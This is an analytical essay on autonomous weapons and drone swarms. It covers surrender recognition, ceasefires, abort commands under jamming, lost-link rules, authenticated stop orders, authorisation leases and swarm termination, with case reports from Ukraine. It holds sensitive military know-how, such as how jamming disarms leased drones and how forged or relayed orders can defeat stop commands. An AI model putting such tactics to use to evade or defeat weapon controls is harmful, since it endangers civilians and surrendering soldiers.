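Soldiers also miss surrenders, so perhaps autonomous weapons should be judged against them. Trabucco's *Beyond the Ban* compares how well autonomous weapons and human soldiers can comply with the law of war. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), a reply to critics who argue that such weapons cannot recognise surrender, concedes "very real limitations" but presents modern autonomous weapons as a step towards less brutal war. *Warfare* cites research suggesting that up to 45% of American soldiers and 60% of Marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. A machine that recorded every attack might be easier to investigate. However, these figures are about covering up crimes. They don't show how often soldiers fail to recognise a surrender, and without that rate nobody can show that a machine does as well as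 a soldier.

A well-known case from the Iraq War suggests that an attacker can recognise an attempt to surrender and still not accept it. The crew of an American Apache helicopter killed two insurgents who they knew were trying to surrender. As Articles of War recounts, the crew had legal advice that ground forces cannot surrender to an aircraft and that the men were still valid targets. Some lawyers still hold that view, because an aircrew cannot take prisoners. The article favours the more common view that surrender to an aircraft can be valid if the circumstances make it feasible to accept. A machine built on the stricter view would repeat the Apache crew's decision every time, however good its camera was. A mistake in software affects every copy, whereas another crew might have questioned the advice.

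A more radical proposal, from ICRAC, is that autonomous weapons should never be permitted to engage human targets. This would remove most of the problem, since radars and missiles cannot surrender, but not all of it, because many military objects have crews. A weapon that recognises only tanks will not detect that a crew has climbed out to surrender, so it could attack the tank while they stand beside it. Radar crews are easier to protect, because switching off the radar also removes the signal that a radar-seeking munition follows, and the munition can end its attack without having to recognise the surrender.

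### Soldiers who surrendered to machines in Ukraine

Russian soldiers have been surrendering to Ukrainian drones since 2022, at first mostly to small unarmed or lightly armed quadcopters. Under the Ukrainian government's "I Want to Live" programme, a soldier arranges the surrender through a hotline or chatbot, goes to a meeting point, faces the drone and raises both hands. The operator moves the drone up and down to show that he has understood, then leads the soldier to Ukrainian troops. A person watches throughout and interprets everything the soldier does. Articles of War compares the operator to a lone infantryman sent to collect a group of prisoners.

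Later captures also involved ground robots. In the summer of 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade captured Russians in the Kharkiv region with drones and ground robots, according to Adevărul's *Trei soldați ruși s-au predat în fața unui robot de luptă ucrainean* (2026). DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, describes an operation by the same brigade near Kharkiv in which Russians surrendered to explosive drones and an explosive ground robot without any Ukrainian soldier entering the area. Someone may still have been watching, because drones of this kind normally send video to a pilot.

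The best-documented case is a video from January 2026 in which three Russians surrender to a DevDroid robot armed with a machine gun. enikos.gr's *Βίντεο*, a Greek news report, describes the robot as remote-controlled, so a human operator may have recognised the surrender, although Tangermann (2026), in *Russian Soldiers Seen Surrendering to Gun-Wielding Robot*, reports that the robot can use AI to identify targets. Both accounts mention an aerial drone observing the scene. Fedorishin, whose company does not get full details from army units, suspected that Ukrainian soldiers were also nearby. Adevărul reports that aerial drones had been attacking the three men before they came out.

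The scene in the video would also be hard for software to interpret. The men wear white winter clothing and one is covered in blood. According to enikos.gr, they lie in the snow as the robot approaches, get up, raise their hands and lie down again. A person can easily follow this sequence, but a detector that checked single images might classify the men as surrendering while their hands were up and as riflemen in firing position a few seconds later.

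In the largest and most recent claim, Kyiv says it captured more than 250 Russians in the Donbas with the help of robots dropped behind their lines and armoured vehicles full of explosives (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026, *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation*). Walsroder Zeitung's *Ukraine-Krieg* (2026) describes these robots as remote-controlled too.

These cases show that soldiers will surrender to a machine and that a remote operator can accept, but they are not evidence that software can recognise a surrender. An operator does not guarantee safety either. Geneva Call's *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2026) lists attacks on people who have clearly expressed an intention to surrender among the typical violations committed with unmanned systems. Soldiers who have learned that raising their hands to a drone can save them may also do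 so in front of an autonomous one, which can look identical from the ground but has no operator to see them.

### Ten people in a thousand

Even an accurate surrender detector can produce mostly false alarms if few of the people it examines are surrendering. Suppose a group of drones examines 1,000 people, of whom 10 are surrendering and 990 are lawful targets. The software correctly flags 95% of the people who are surrendering and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, and a drone holds its attack each time someone is flagged. On average, this produces 9.5 correct holds and 19.8 false ones, so only about a third of the holds are correct.

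The commander can set the software to require stronger evidence before it holds an attack. The first row of the table uses the figures above, and the other two show possible results of stricter settings. All the rates are invented for illustration.

| Surrenders caught | Others wrongly flagged | Surrendering people attacked | False holds | Share of holds that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2% | 0.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
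| 80% | 0.5% | 2 | 5.0 | 62% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 | 1.0 | 83% |

The commander is under pressure to choose a row nearer the bottom of the table. He sees the false holds, because each is an enemy soldier who got away and may kill one of his own men the next day. The other kind of error is harder to see, because a man killed while surrendering looks afterwards like any other dead soldier unless the drone sent back video and someone watched it. Moving from the first row to the second would look like a clear improvement to the commander's staff because there would be about fifteen fewer false holds, but it would also quadruple the number of surrendering people attacked.

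The right setting also changes with the battle. If a unit collapses and 200 of the 1,000 are surrendering, the original software produces 190 correct holds and 16 false ones, so 92% of its holds are correct. A commander who had learned to distrust the holds in an ordinary week would be badly wrong to keep doing so.

A real drone also looks at each person many times. If it looked 60 times, with a 2% chance of wrongly flagging a lawful target each time, and held its attack after a single flag, it would spare about 70% of lawful targets. If it attacked after any single look without a flag, it would attack about 95% of the people surrendering. These figures assume that the errors are independent. Successive video images are very similar, so the real effect would be smaller, but the rule for combining the looks may still matter as much as the accuracy of each one.

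An enemy can exploit a generous setting. Suppose that 100 of the 990 learn to raise their hands when they hear a drone, and that the software cannot tell them from people who are really surrendering. It now produces about 122 holds, of which 8% are for real surrenders. The commander then has a strong reason to switch the function off, which would remove protection from the ten people who are really surrendering.

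No armed force or manufacturer appears to have published a test of how well a weapon recognises surrender, so there are no real rates to put in the table. There also seems to be no public trial from 2025 or 2026, with a stated design and error rates, that measures how changes in light, weather or camouflage affect a fielded autonomous weapon's target recognition. A tester would need 59 trials without a miss to show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than 5% of surrenders. Showing this separately for each combination of five gestures, four kinds of light and three camera heights would take 3,540 trials. Because the trials would use volunteers, they still would not measure how well the detector recognises surrender by people who are frightened, hurt or half buried in a trench.

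### Ceasefires

A better camera does not help a weapon detect a ceasefire, because a ceasefire is an agreement made elsewhere, and the soldiers and guns in a trench can look the same a minute before it starts and a minute after. Soldiers may also stop firing for other reasons, so a quiet front line does not prove that a ceasefire has begun.

The Hague Regulations of 1907 require the parties to give the authorities and the troops official and timely notice of an armistice. Fighting stops when they receive the notice or on a date fixed in advance, but a drone without a radio link cannot receive the notice.

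If the crew knows about a ceasefire before launch, it can easily set the weapon's timer to run out when the ceasefire begins, or set the geofence to exclude an area under a local truce. A ceasefire agreed after launch is harder to handle. Suppose a crew launches a munition with nine hours' endurance at 6 a.m., and at 9 a.m. the two governments agree to stop fighting at noon. The munition may keep looking for targets to attack until 3 p.m., even if everyone responsible for it wants it to stop.

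Sparrow's torpedo example suggests that the crew that launched the weapon has committed no crime if the target was lawful at launch. But the strike may still endanger the armistice. Under the Hague Regulations, a serious violation of an armistice entitles the other side to denounce it and, in urgent cases, to resume fighting at once. A side that loses a radar crew after the armistice begins has no simple way to tell a stray munition from a deliberate attack.

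The parties could delay the ceasefire until the last munition in the air has run out of fuel, but this would prolong the war by several hours. They could also tell each other which weapons are still searching and where, although this would reveal military secrets to an enemy who may soon be fighting again. If they do neither, the crew can honour a noon ceasefire only by getting a command through to a munition already in flight.

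## When the stop command does not arrive

A command to a munition in flight usually travels by radio, which the enemy has good reason to jam. Ukrainian and Russian forces jam signals so heavily along the front that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach a target, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. Designers have responded by giving drones enough autonomy to finish an attack alone. Such a drone can keep attacking when its radio is jammed, but its operator can't use that radio link to call off the attack.

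### Why an abort is hardest to send near the target

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that the drone receives, drowning out the operator's stop command if the noise is stronger at the drone's antenna. In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. Suppose the operator is 10 kilometres from the drone, a jammer beside the target is 500 metres from it, and both transmit with the same power. At the drone, the jammer's signal is (10,000 ÷ 500)², or 400, times as strong as the operator's. Once the drone is 100 metres from the jammer, the ratio is about 10,000. Directional antennas and signals that hop between frequencies partly offset the operator's disadvantage, but it keeps growing as the drone approaches the target.

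The operator may keep receiving the drone's video after jamming has blocked the commands, because the video receiver is near the operator and far from the jammer. The operator could therefore watch a family walk into view and be unable to call the drone off.

Links also fail without jamming. A hill or a row of houses can block the signal as the drone descends. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, says that the Hornet, an attack drone that communicates through Starlink, sometimes loses its satellite connection during steep dives and hard manoeuvres. Dnes.bg, a Bulgarian news site, relays his remarks from Business Insider. The pilot may also be dead and unable to send the command, since drone pilots have become prime targets.

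Fibre-optic drones are an exception. They trail a thin cable that nobody can jam and that can carry commands, including an abort. However, the cable limits their range and can snap.

### What a drone does when its link fails

A drone that loses contact follows a rule that its designers or crew chose beforehand, called its lost-link behaviour. It first needs a test for whether the link is lost. Suppose the ground station sends one message a second and a quarter of them get through. If the drone treats the link as lost after five silent seconds, it will often be wrong, because 24% of five-second periods will be silent even though the link still works (0.75⁵). If it waits 20 seconds, only 0.3% of 20-second periods will be silent, but whenever the link really fails, the drone will keep acting on its last orders for 20 seconds.

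| Behaviour | Safe when | Dangerous when |
|---|---|---|
| Return | The drone knows its position and the landing site is clear | Spoofing has shifted its computed position, or its route takes a live warhead over friendly troops |
| Loiter | The link will probably recover soon and the drone holds its fire | It keeps searching for targets, or runs out of power above a town |
| Land | The ground is empty and the fuze goes dead on landing | A child or an enemy soldier finds it |
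| Self-destruct | Nobody is below | A brief loss of signal sets it off above people |
| Continue | A person has chosen the target and only seconds remain | It still has to find a target, or the reason for the attack has gone |

These rules mostly govern where the drone goes. A separate setting controls whether it may attack on the way, and a drone that loiters with its target recognition on is still looking for targets to attack. A cautious designer would make the drone hold fire first, then climb, which often restores the line of sight, then wait a minute or two and fly home. To get home under jamming, it must navigate without satellites. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes some drones that already do this on the way out by recognizing landmarks.

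No single response to a lost link is right for a whole flight. Self-destruction may be sensible over a river but disastrous two minutes later over a market. The drone usually can't determine why the link failed. Its receiver gets no signal whether the operator has died or a hill is in the way, though the link will come back only in the second case. A crew can divide the route into zones with different rules, but then the drone has to detect which zone it is in.

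Of the five behaviours, only continuing lets the attack go on, and the longer the drone flies alone, the more can go wrong. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, a Ukrainian news report, warns that if a drone is sent 200 kilometres on its own, an error along the way could turn it into a threat to civilians or friendly forces. Under the US directive, semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms must not select and engage targets that no operator had chosen if communications fail.

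### Finishing an attack that a person began

Terminal guidance falls on the permitted side of that line. An operator marks a target on the video, and software tracks it and steers the drone into it, even if the link then fails. Soldiers also call this last-mile autonomy, and both sides in Ukraine use it routinely. Amy McAuliffe of the University of Notre Dame wrote in Salon that a Ukrainian drone used it in November 2025 to hit what was probably a Russian tank, after jamming or some other disruption had cut the drone's link. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a module, the TFL-1, that adds terminal guidance to other makers' drones. The module costs from $150, and the company claims it raises hit rates two to five times.

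Once the link drops, nobody can abort the dive. The danger is still fairly small, because a person saw the target shortly before and the drone has only a short distance left to fly. A drone flying at 40 metres a second takes 12.5 seconds to cover 500 metres, a typical range for such guidance. A tank crew could climb out and surrender in that time. The software can also lose the marked vehicle in smoke and lock on to a similar one nearby, and no operator could prevent that unintended engagement.

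Some attacks leave more to the software. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia on trucks and attacked air bases with them. Ukraine said that drones that lost their signal used AI to follow their planned routes, and that their warheads activated automatically when they detected targets. People had chosen the bases and the kind of target, but it is unclear from this account whether a person had also chosen each aircraft.

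### The V2U

The V2U, a small Russian fixed-wing attack drone, can search for a target that no operator has marked. Ukrainian analysts who took apart recovered drones found an Nvidia computer able to run image-recognition software. According to McAuliffe, the V2U can select and attack targets without any action by an operator after launch. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* reports that Ukrainian forces intercepted one near Pokrovsk in October 2025.

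The V2U also navigates by sight. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that Ukrainian intelligence believes the drone compares its camera's view with stored photographs of the terrain, and so depends less on satellite positioning. The same article lists a wireless adapter among the drone's parts. But variants recovered in late 2025 no longer contained the communications equipment that would suggest an operator was in control.

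If a drone with terminal guidance loses its link, its operator can no longer abort the attack. The operator of a V2U without a receiver can never abort in flight, and a lost-link behaviour would not help because there is no link to lose. Only a termination condition or an empty battery can end the drone's search. McAuliffe notes that Russian officials define human control partly as the ability to deactivate a weapon or to limit its targets. Operators can limit the targets of such a V2U, but nobody can deactivate it in flight.

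The hardware shows what a V2U could do, but the drone may have done less on a given flight. Ukrainian air-defence experts said that some V2U tests covered only last-mile guidance, according to Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă”*, a Romanian version of a New York Times investigation.

Western companies are also demonstrating attacks that need no communications link. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* describes a Swedish trial in which a drone found and attacked an armoured engineering vehicle in under 320 seconds without needing to communicate. A designated pilot stood by as a failsafe, but would be unable to intervene under the jamming that the drone is meant to withstand.

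### The Zaporizhzhia strike of 6 July 2026

The best-documented deaths linked to a drone of this kind occurred in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city about 14 kilometres from the front. The main account is a New York Times investigation by Kramer (2026), *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. The investigation relies on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined wreckage from this strike and others in the city.

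On the morning of 6 July, Russian operators sent a Molniya, a cheap mass-produced drone that looks like a model aeroplane, towards a particular petrol station. It flew in a group of about six drones, according to the regional governor, the city's air-defence commander and an air-defence crew on duty. None was transmitting radio signals. The experts and officials say that once the drone was near the station, its software chose the exact point to hit, most likely the propane tanks. The drone crashed into a wall on the way and exploded. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who had tried to run, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48. Hindustan Times reports that people were sheltering near the wall, which was part of an apartment building, and that all three victims died later of their injuries, Bubynets in hospital.

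Accounts differ on whether the drone hit the petrol station. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія вдарила по заправці у Запоріжжі* (2026) reports that the governor said that day that a drone had struck the station's premises and damaged cars there. Holovne v Ukraini's *Удар по АЗС у Запоріжжі* (2026) reports that the emergency service also listed the station itself as damaged. The Times investigation came seven weeks later and drew on forensic work, so it is the better guide to where the fatal drone exploded. That drone probably missed the station, though fragments or another drone in the group could still have damaged it. A second attack may also have confused the early reports, because a city official quoted in Censor.net's *Россия ударила по АЗС в Запорожье* (2026) said that Russian forces struck a petrol station again a few hours later.

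Part of the case for autonomy is that the drones carried cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator. This alone proves little, since a drone can follow a pre-programmed route without a radio. Investigators also found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars. A drone on a fixed route needs a computer if it steers by comparing camera images with stored terrain, and these modules contained terrain images. The Times therefore goes a little too far in reasoning that a drone on a fixed route would not need one.

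The third part is the strongest. The module was unencrypted, and Ukrainian officials said its code showed which kinds of target the drone had learned to attack, including propane tanks. Mint's *Is Russia using Nvidia minicomputers to power AI drones?* lists petrol stations among the learned targets. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its own, but the interpretation of the code comes only from the Ukrainian side.

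Parts of this account are still inferred. Reporters saw wreckage from two drones that had not exploded, but Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the Times article. Nobody outside Russia knows what, if anything, the fatal drone's software locked on to in the last seconds before it hit the wall. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said that this "would be" the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. There is good evidence that Russia was testing self-targeting drones over the city. The most likely explanation is still that this drone chose its own aim point, but the evidence for that is weaker.

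It is also unclear how much the drone chose. McAuliffe calls its autonomy less comprehensive than the V2U's, because people selected the petrol station and the software only picked the spot. Under the US definition, the drone might even be semi-autonomous if a petrol station counts as a single target. Hindustan Times describes the same facts differently, saying that operators sent a drone to an area without designating a target.

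Nothing suggests that anyone tried to stop the attack. Local air-defence officials say that Russia had deliberately aimed test drones at petrol stations, and a piloted drone with a perfect link could have killed the same people. But no order could have reached this drone during its flight, so the operators could not have called it off. At 40 metres a second, a flight of 14 kilometres takes nearly six minutes.

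### Fifteen seconds

A stop order may arrive too late even if the drone's receiver works. Suppose a drone flying at 40 metres a second is 600 metres from a target vehicle when a man steps out with his hands up. The operator has 15 seconds to notice him, decide to stop the attack and get the order to the drone before it hits.

| Step | Clear link | Jammed link |
|---|---|---|
| The operator notices | 6 s | 6 s |
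| The operator decides | 4 s | 4 s |
| The command gets through | 2 s | 4 s on average |
| The drone turns away | 2 s | 2 s |
| **Total** | **14 s** | **16 s** |

With a clear link, the abort succeeds with one second, or 40 metres, to spare. The jammed column assumes the station sends one message a second, each with a one-in-four chance of arriving. The average wait is then four seconds (1 ÷ ¼), and with that delay the drone hits the vehicle one second before it would have finished turning.

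The actual delay varies widely around the average. The command leaves some margin only if it arrives on the first or second attempt, which has a probability of 1 − 0.75², or about 44%. If it arrives on the third, the four steps take exactly 15 seconds, leaving no margin. For a 95% chance of getting the command through, the operator has to allow 11 seconds for sending, which brings the total to 23 seconds. The man would then have to appear while the drone was still 920 metres away.

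Jamming tends to block messages in long runs, so ten copies of a stop command sent during the same burst of noise may all fail. Sending ten copies a second would help a great deal if each had an independent chance of arriving.

### What silence tells the commander

Speed matters less when the stop order is for a ceasefire. The operator of the munition launched at 6 a.m. has three hours between the agreement and the start of the ceasefire to send the order repeatedly, and only one copy has to arrive. The commander also wants to know whether the order arrived, because he may have to warn the other side about a stray weapon.

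A drone can acknowledge a stop order with a short reply, but the reply can get lost too. It also reveals the drone's position to enemy receivers, so some designers may leave it out. If no reply comes, the operator cannot tell whether the order never arrived or the drone obeyed it and the reply was lost.

Computer scientists know a stricter version of this as the Two Generals problem. Two generals on opposite hills will win only if they attack together, and their messengers have to cross a valley that the enemy holds. No agreed exchange of messages can guarantee that both attack or neither does. If some exchange could, there would be a shortest one. The enemy might capture its last messenger, so the plan would have to work without him. But then a shorter exchange would be enough, which is a contradiction.

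Stop commands can still work despite this result. The generals must act together, but a drone can stop as soon as it receives the order, even though an unreliable link can't guarantee that the operator will know it has stopped.

He can still estimate the odds. Suppose he sends the order ten times, and each order and each reply has an independent one-in-four chance of getting through. The chance that no order arrives is 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%. The chance that he hears nothing is 52%, because an order and its reply both get through only once in 16 attempts on average. If he hears nothing after ten attempts, the chance that the drone missed every order is therefore 5.6 ÷ 52, or about 11%. He can be fairly confident that at least one order arrived, but he should not send an ambulance into the search area on that basis. The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, so it does not apply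 if the drone is behind a ridge that blocked all ten orders.

A reply also has to report whether the drone has stopped its attack. "Order received" may mean only that the radio worked, while a software fault keeps the attack running. A more useful reply would come after the drone had turned away and would state its heading and whether its warhead was still armed.

### Forged stop commands

A drone that obeys every stop command it receives is easy to defeat, because the enemy can send one. The usual defence is authentication, a check that the command comes from someone who holds a secret key. In a simple version, the ground station and the drone store the same key. The station combines the command with the key in a mathematical function and attaches the result, called a tag. The drone repeats the calculation and obeys only if the tags match. A random guess at a 32-bit tag succeeds about once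 in 4.3 billion attempts. An enemy making a thousand guesses a second would need about 50 days on average, and designers can easily make the tag longer.

The enemy could instead record a genuine stop command and broadcast it again later. To prevent this, the station numbers its messages, and the drone rejects any message whose number it has already received.

Authentication cannot get a message through jamming, and it does not protect against an enemy who has captured the ground station or obtained the key. The module in Zaporizhzhia stored its maps unencrypted. If a fleet shared one key and stored it the same way, an enemy who recovered a single dud could stop every drone. Giving each drone its own key limits the loss to one drone. Digital signatures are safer because the drone stores only a public key, which can check an order but cannot create one.

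Every check also adds a way for a genuine order to fail. A technician may load last week's key, or a replacement ground station may number its orders from one again, so the drone rejects them as old.

A drone that obeys a forged stop command wastes an attack, while one that rejects a real stop command may kill someone. That difference is a reason to require less proof for an order to stop than for an order to attack. But an enemy who discovered the weaker check would use it against every drone, and commanders would soon want the check removed. Building a drone with no receiver prevents forged stop commands from working, and also prevents real ones from working.

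### Permission that expires

An authorisation lease lets a drone attack only for a set time, and the permission expires unless an operator renews it. Some trains use the same principle and brake if the driver lets go of a handle. The drone needs only a clock to enforce the lease, so the limit holds even if communications fail.

With a ten-minute lease, the operator in the ceasefire example only has to stop renewing at 11.50, and the munition loses its permission to attack by noon. He doesn't have to contact the munition, and jamming can't extend the permission. He doesn't need an acknowledgement either, provided that the clock and the software work. The renewals must be authenticated and numbered, or the enemy could replay old ones to provoke a violation of the ceasefire.

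A lease does little to protect the man with his hands up. Even a 60-second lease lasts four times as long as the whole dive, and a drone can fly 2.4 kilometres in that time. Designers also have to decide what happens when a lease expires during a dive. A drone that must always turn away may already be too low to do so, but if it may always finish the dive, the lease limits only when it can start an attack.

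A very short lease can easily expire by accident. If a drone is sent one renewal message a second, and each has a one-in-four chance of success, a ten-second lease would almost certainly expire at some point during a half-hour flight. The chance falls to about 8% for a 30-second lease and about one in 70,000 for a 60-second lease. These figures again assume that messages succeed or fail independently.

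A deliberate jammer can defeat any of these settings by blocking every message for longer than the lease. A few minutes of jamming disarms every leased drone within range, so the enemy doesn't need to forge a stop command. If a jammer protects a radar, the munitions sent to destroy the radar may disarm just as they arrive. Commanders would therefore have a strong reason to lengthen the lease, but a nine-hour lease doesn't limit a munition that flies for nine hours.

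A compromise is to match the lease to the time the drone is expected to spend out of contact. If it must cross 12 kilometres of jamming at 40 metres a second, it needs five minutes, so the operator could grant a lease of six or seven minutes just before it enters. He then accepts that he cannot stop it during that time, and has reason to check the area first. This works only if the enemy's jamming reaches about as far as he expects.

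A lease also protects people only if someone decides each time whether to renew it. Renewing by hand every 30 seconds is tedious, so a crew may let the ground station do it automatically. The station would then keep renewing the lease as long as it had power and a working link, even if the operator had died an hour earlier. With 20 drones in the air, some may receive a renewal that others miss, leaving part of the swarm armed after the rest has stopped.

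## Why a swarm is harder to stop than one drone

An order to stop a single drone either works or fails, but an order to stop 200 drones can partly work. Most may stop while a few carry on, and those few may react to the ones that stopped. A swarm can therefore fail in ways that a single drone cannot, even if every drone in it would pass a test on its own.

### Swarms and drones launched together

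Journalists and manufacturers call almost any large group of drones a swarm. Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, reserves the word for groups that coordinate, and suggests "proto-swarms" for drones that only attack at the same time. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report for a Dutch project on swarms for soldiers and emergency services, Longo (2026) uses a stricter definition that requires the coordination to be decentralised.

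Drones in a swarm coordinate, so one that stops can change what its neighbours do. If 200 drones fly separate routes instead, each one that misses a stop order is a separate failure.

Few of the groups reported in 2025 and 2026 clearly pass Verbruggen's test. The half-dozen drones that flew towards the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia transmitted no radio signals, so they probably did not coordinate in flight. The US Navy tested autonomous boats from several companies in 2025, but according to Reuters, the United States is still trying to build a fleet that moves in swarms without human command. The best candidate for an armed swarm is the group of 20 Kargus that STM announced in May 2026. Verbruggen wrote in 2019 that operational military swarms were a few decades away. Her estimate looks too cautious if STM's account is roughly right, although an exercise is much easier than combat.

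An older American project, Golden Horde, linked guided bombs so they could communicate in flight. According to Project Ploughshares' *Autonomous collaborative weapons*, two of the bombs failed to engage the correct target in December 2020 because of software problems, while four appeared to hit theirs the following February. The bombs could carry out only group behaviours, called "plays", that people had approved beforehand. Restricting a swarm to approved plays makes it more predictable, but the operator can call off an attack only if the designers included a play for that.

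### How a stop order spreads

Suppose an operator tries to stop 200 drones by radio, and each transmission has a 95% chance of reaching a given receiver. How many drones stop depends on how the swarm is organised.

Under central control, one leader commands every drone. If the leader of a 200-drone swarm broadcasts the order to stop, about 190 drones receive it almost at once and about 10 miss it. If the leader has to address the drones individually, at 20 a second, the last one waits ten seconds. If the enemy destroys the leader, nobody can send the order until a replacement takes over.

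Under hierarchical control, orders pass down through layers. Suppose the operator commands ten lead drones, each of which commands 19 followers. A follower receives the order to stop only if two transmissions succeed. If each transmission has a 95% chance of success, the follower has about a 90% chance (0.95²) of receiving the order. On average, 19 of the 200 drones now miss it. The misses also come in clumps, because a lead drone that misses the order can't pass it on to its 19 followers. There is about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that at least one leader misses it, in which case at least 20 drones continue the attack.

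Under distributed control there is no leader, and the drones can pass a stop order from neighbour to neighbour. If they fly in a grid of 20 by 10 and relay messages once a second to the nearest drone on each side, an order that enters at one corner takes 28 seconds to reach the opposite one. A drone flying at 40 metres a second covers 1.1 kilometres in that time. But most drones have four neighbours, and if each copy of the order has an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance that all four fail is only about six in a million. A relay network can also carry an order around a hill. If the network stays connected, the swarm may be easier to stop than 200 separate drones that each need their own link to the ground.

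A drone may receive a stop order and still not stop, because the drones in a distributed swarm make decisions together. Verbruggen describes swarms that reach a consensus, for example by voting or holding an auction, and swarms in which each drone responds only to those around it and a collective pattern emerges. If the software treats a stop order as one vote among 200, the other votes will override it. If each drone keeps adjusting its speed to match its neighbours, the moving drones may set the stopped ones moving again. Verbruggen writes that an operator cannot command such a swarm as a whole, because only the individual drones physically exist. She also cites researchers who think it might be difficult to abort a mission if the swarm starts to act dangerously. A designer can avoid the voting problem by making each drone carry out a stop order without consulting the others.

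### Ten drones behind a hill

An operator whose stop order misses 10 of 200 drones will send it again. If each broadcast has an independent 95% chance of reaching each drone, the expected number of drones that miss three broadcasts is 200 × 0.05³, or 0.025. The chance that every drone receives the order at least once is about 97.5%.

But suppose the 10 drones missed the first broadcast because they were behind a hill. They will miss every later broadcast too, for as long as they stay there. The operator can't tell the two cases apart from the first broadcast, because in both, 190 drones reply and 10 do not.

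The operator can use the second broadcast to tell the cases apart if the drones acknowledge orders and the replies get through. If the losses are independent, nine or ten of the ten silent drones should now answer, and the chance that all ten miss the order again is about one in ten trillion. If all ten stay silent, they almost certainly share a cause. The operator then has to make a physical change, such as raising the antenna or flying a relay drone over the ridge.

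If the drones behind the hill can still communicate with one another, they form a working swarm of ten whose last order was to attack. Verbruggen quotes a study of swarm operators that found that reliable communication with every member is unrealistic "in most situations", so a commander should expect such splits.

### Conflicting and false orders

A stop order can also be undone when the two parts of a swarm reconnect. Suppose an operator sends stop order number 41 at 10.00, and 190 drones obey. At 10.01 a second ground station, whose crew has not heard about the stop, sends attack order 42 to the ten drones beyond the hill. The ten then fly back into range and exchange messages with the rest. If the software follows the order with the highest number, the other 190 resume the attack.

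Under a rule that a stop order always overrides other orders, the last ten drones would instead stop as soon as they regained contact. The rule needs limits, because a stored copy of yesterday's stop order could otherwise ground today's mission. Each stop order should name the mission it ends, and the drones should resume only after an operator with the right authority releases them.

Relaying also lets an enemy who takes over one drone use it to send invented or altered orders to its neighbours. Digital signatures prevent this, but the drone can still fail to pass on a genuine order to stop. If it is the only link between two halves of the swarm, the half that doesn't receive the order keeps attacking. The drone could also falsely report that every drone beyond it has stopped. To prevent this, each drone has to sign its own confirmation that it has stopped.

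### When another drone takes over the target

As Verbruggen notes, one advantage of a swarm is that other drones can take over when one fails. In a simple version, each drone regularly reports that it is still working on its task. If the reports stop, the software treats the drone as lost and offers its target to the others.

Loss-tolerant task allocation, in which a swarm reassigns the tasks of drones that drop out, could defeat a stop order. Suppose drone 7 is flying towards a truck when the operator sees a family beside it and orders the drone to abort. Drone 7 turns away and gives up its task. The software then lists the truck as an unassigned target and gives it to drone 12, the nearest drone, which attacks. Both drones have followed their instructions, but the family is no safer. This scenario is inferred from how such task allocation works and is not a reported event.

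The same thing could happen after the whole swarm is ordered to stop. If 190 drones stop and 10 do not, those 10 may find 190 abandoned targets on the list. With one warhead each, they can still make only 10 strikes, but they may strike targets that are more valuable or nearer to civilians than the ones the operator originally gave them.

A designer can reduce the risk of another drone taking over a cancelled attack by having the operator cancel the target, not just one drone's attack on it. The cancellation has to reach every drone that might take over. The software also has to distinguish a drone that an operator has stopped from one that the enemy has destroyed. This is hard if a stopped drone switches off its radio, because its neighbours receive no signal in either case. The drone should therefore announce the cancellation before it shuts down, although that message may get lost too.

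### Knowing that every drone has stopped

An operator could check whether a swarm has stopped by asking each drone in turn whether it is idle. This can give a wrong answer even if every message arrives and every reply is true. Suppose drone A replies that it is idle. Drone B then passes its target to A, becomes idle, and replies that it is idle too. Both replies were true when sent, but A is now on its way to attack.

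Computer scientists call this problem termination detection. In 1980 Edsger Dijkstra and Carel Scholten published a solution for work that starts at one machine and spreads to others. Applied to a swarm, it would run as follows:

1. The ground station gives out the first tasks, and any drone with a task may pass further tasks to others.
2. Every message that carries a task must eventually produce a receipt.
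3. An idle drone that receives a task remembers who sent it and holds back the receipt. It sends receipts for any other tasks immediately.
4. The drone releases the receipt it held back only when it is idle again and has received receipts for every task it passed on.
5. When the ground station has all its receipts, no drone is working and no task is still on its way.

In the example, B could not release its own receipt until A had finished with the target, so the station would keep waiting.

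The method never signals the end too early, but it relies on messages arriving and machines continuing to work. If a drone hits a tree before sending its receipt, the station waits forever. This would happen all the time with loitering munitions, because every successful strike destroys a drone that has not yet sent its receipt. The operator would be right not to assume the attack was over, but could not tell whether the missing drone had been destroyed or was still searching.

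A simpler approach is to have a stopped drone refuse every new task until an operator releases it. A reply of "stopped" at 10.00 is then still true at 10.05, so asking each drone in turn works for all those that answer. If a drone doesn't answer, the commander has to treat its search area as dangerous until its time limit or battery has run out.

### Orders that come too soon

Frequent orders can also break up a swarm. In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012), 21 people steered 40 simulated ground robots around a square 100 metres wide in search of 40 targets. Each robot interpreted an order to change direction with a random error. The robots then reduced these errors by averaging their headings with their neighbours' every two seconds. A new order brought the errors back, and the averaging had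 to start again.

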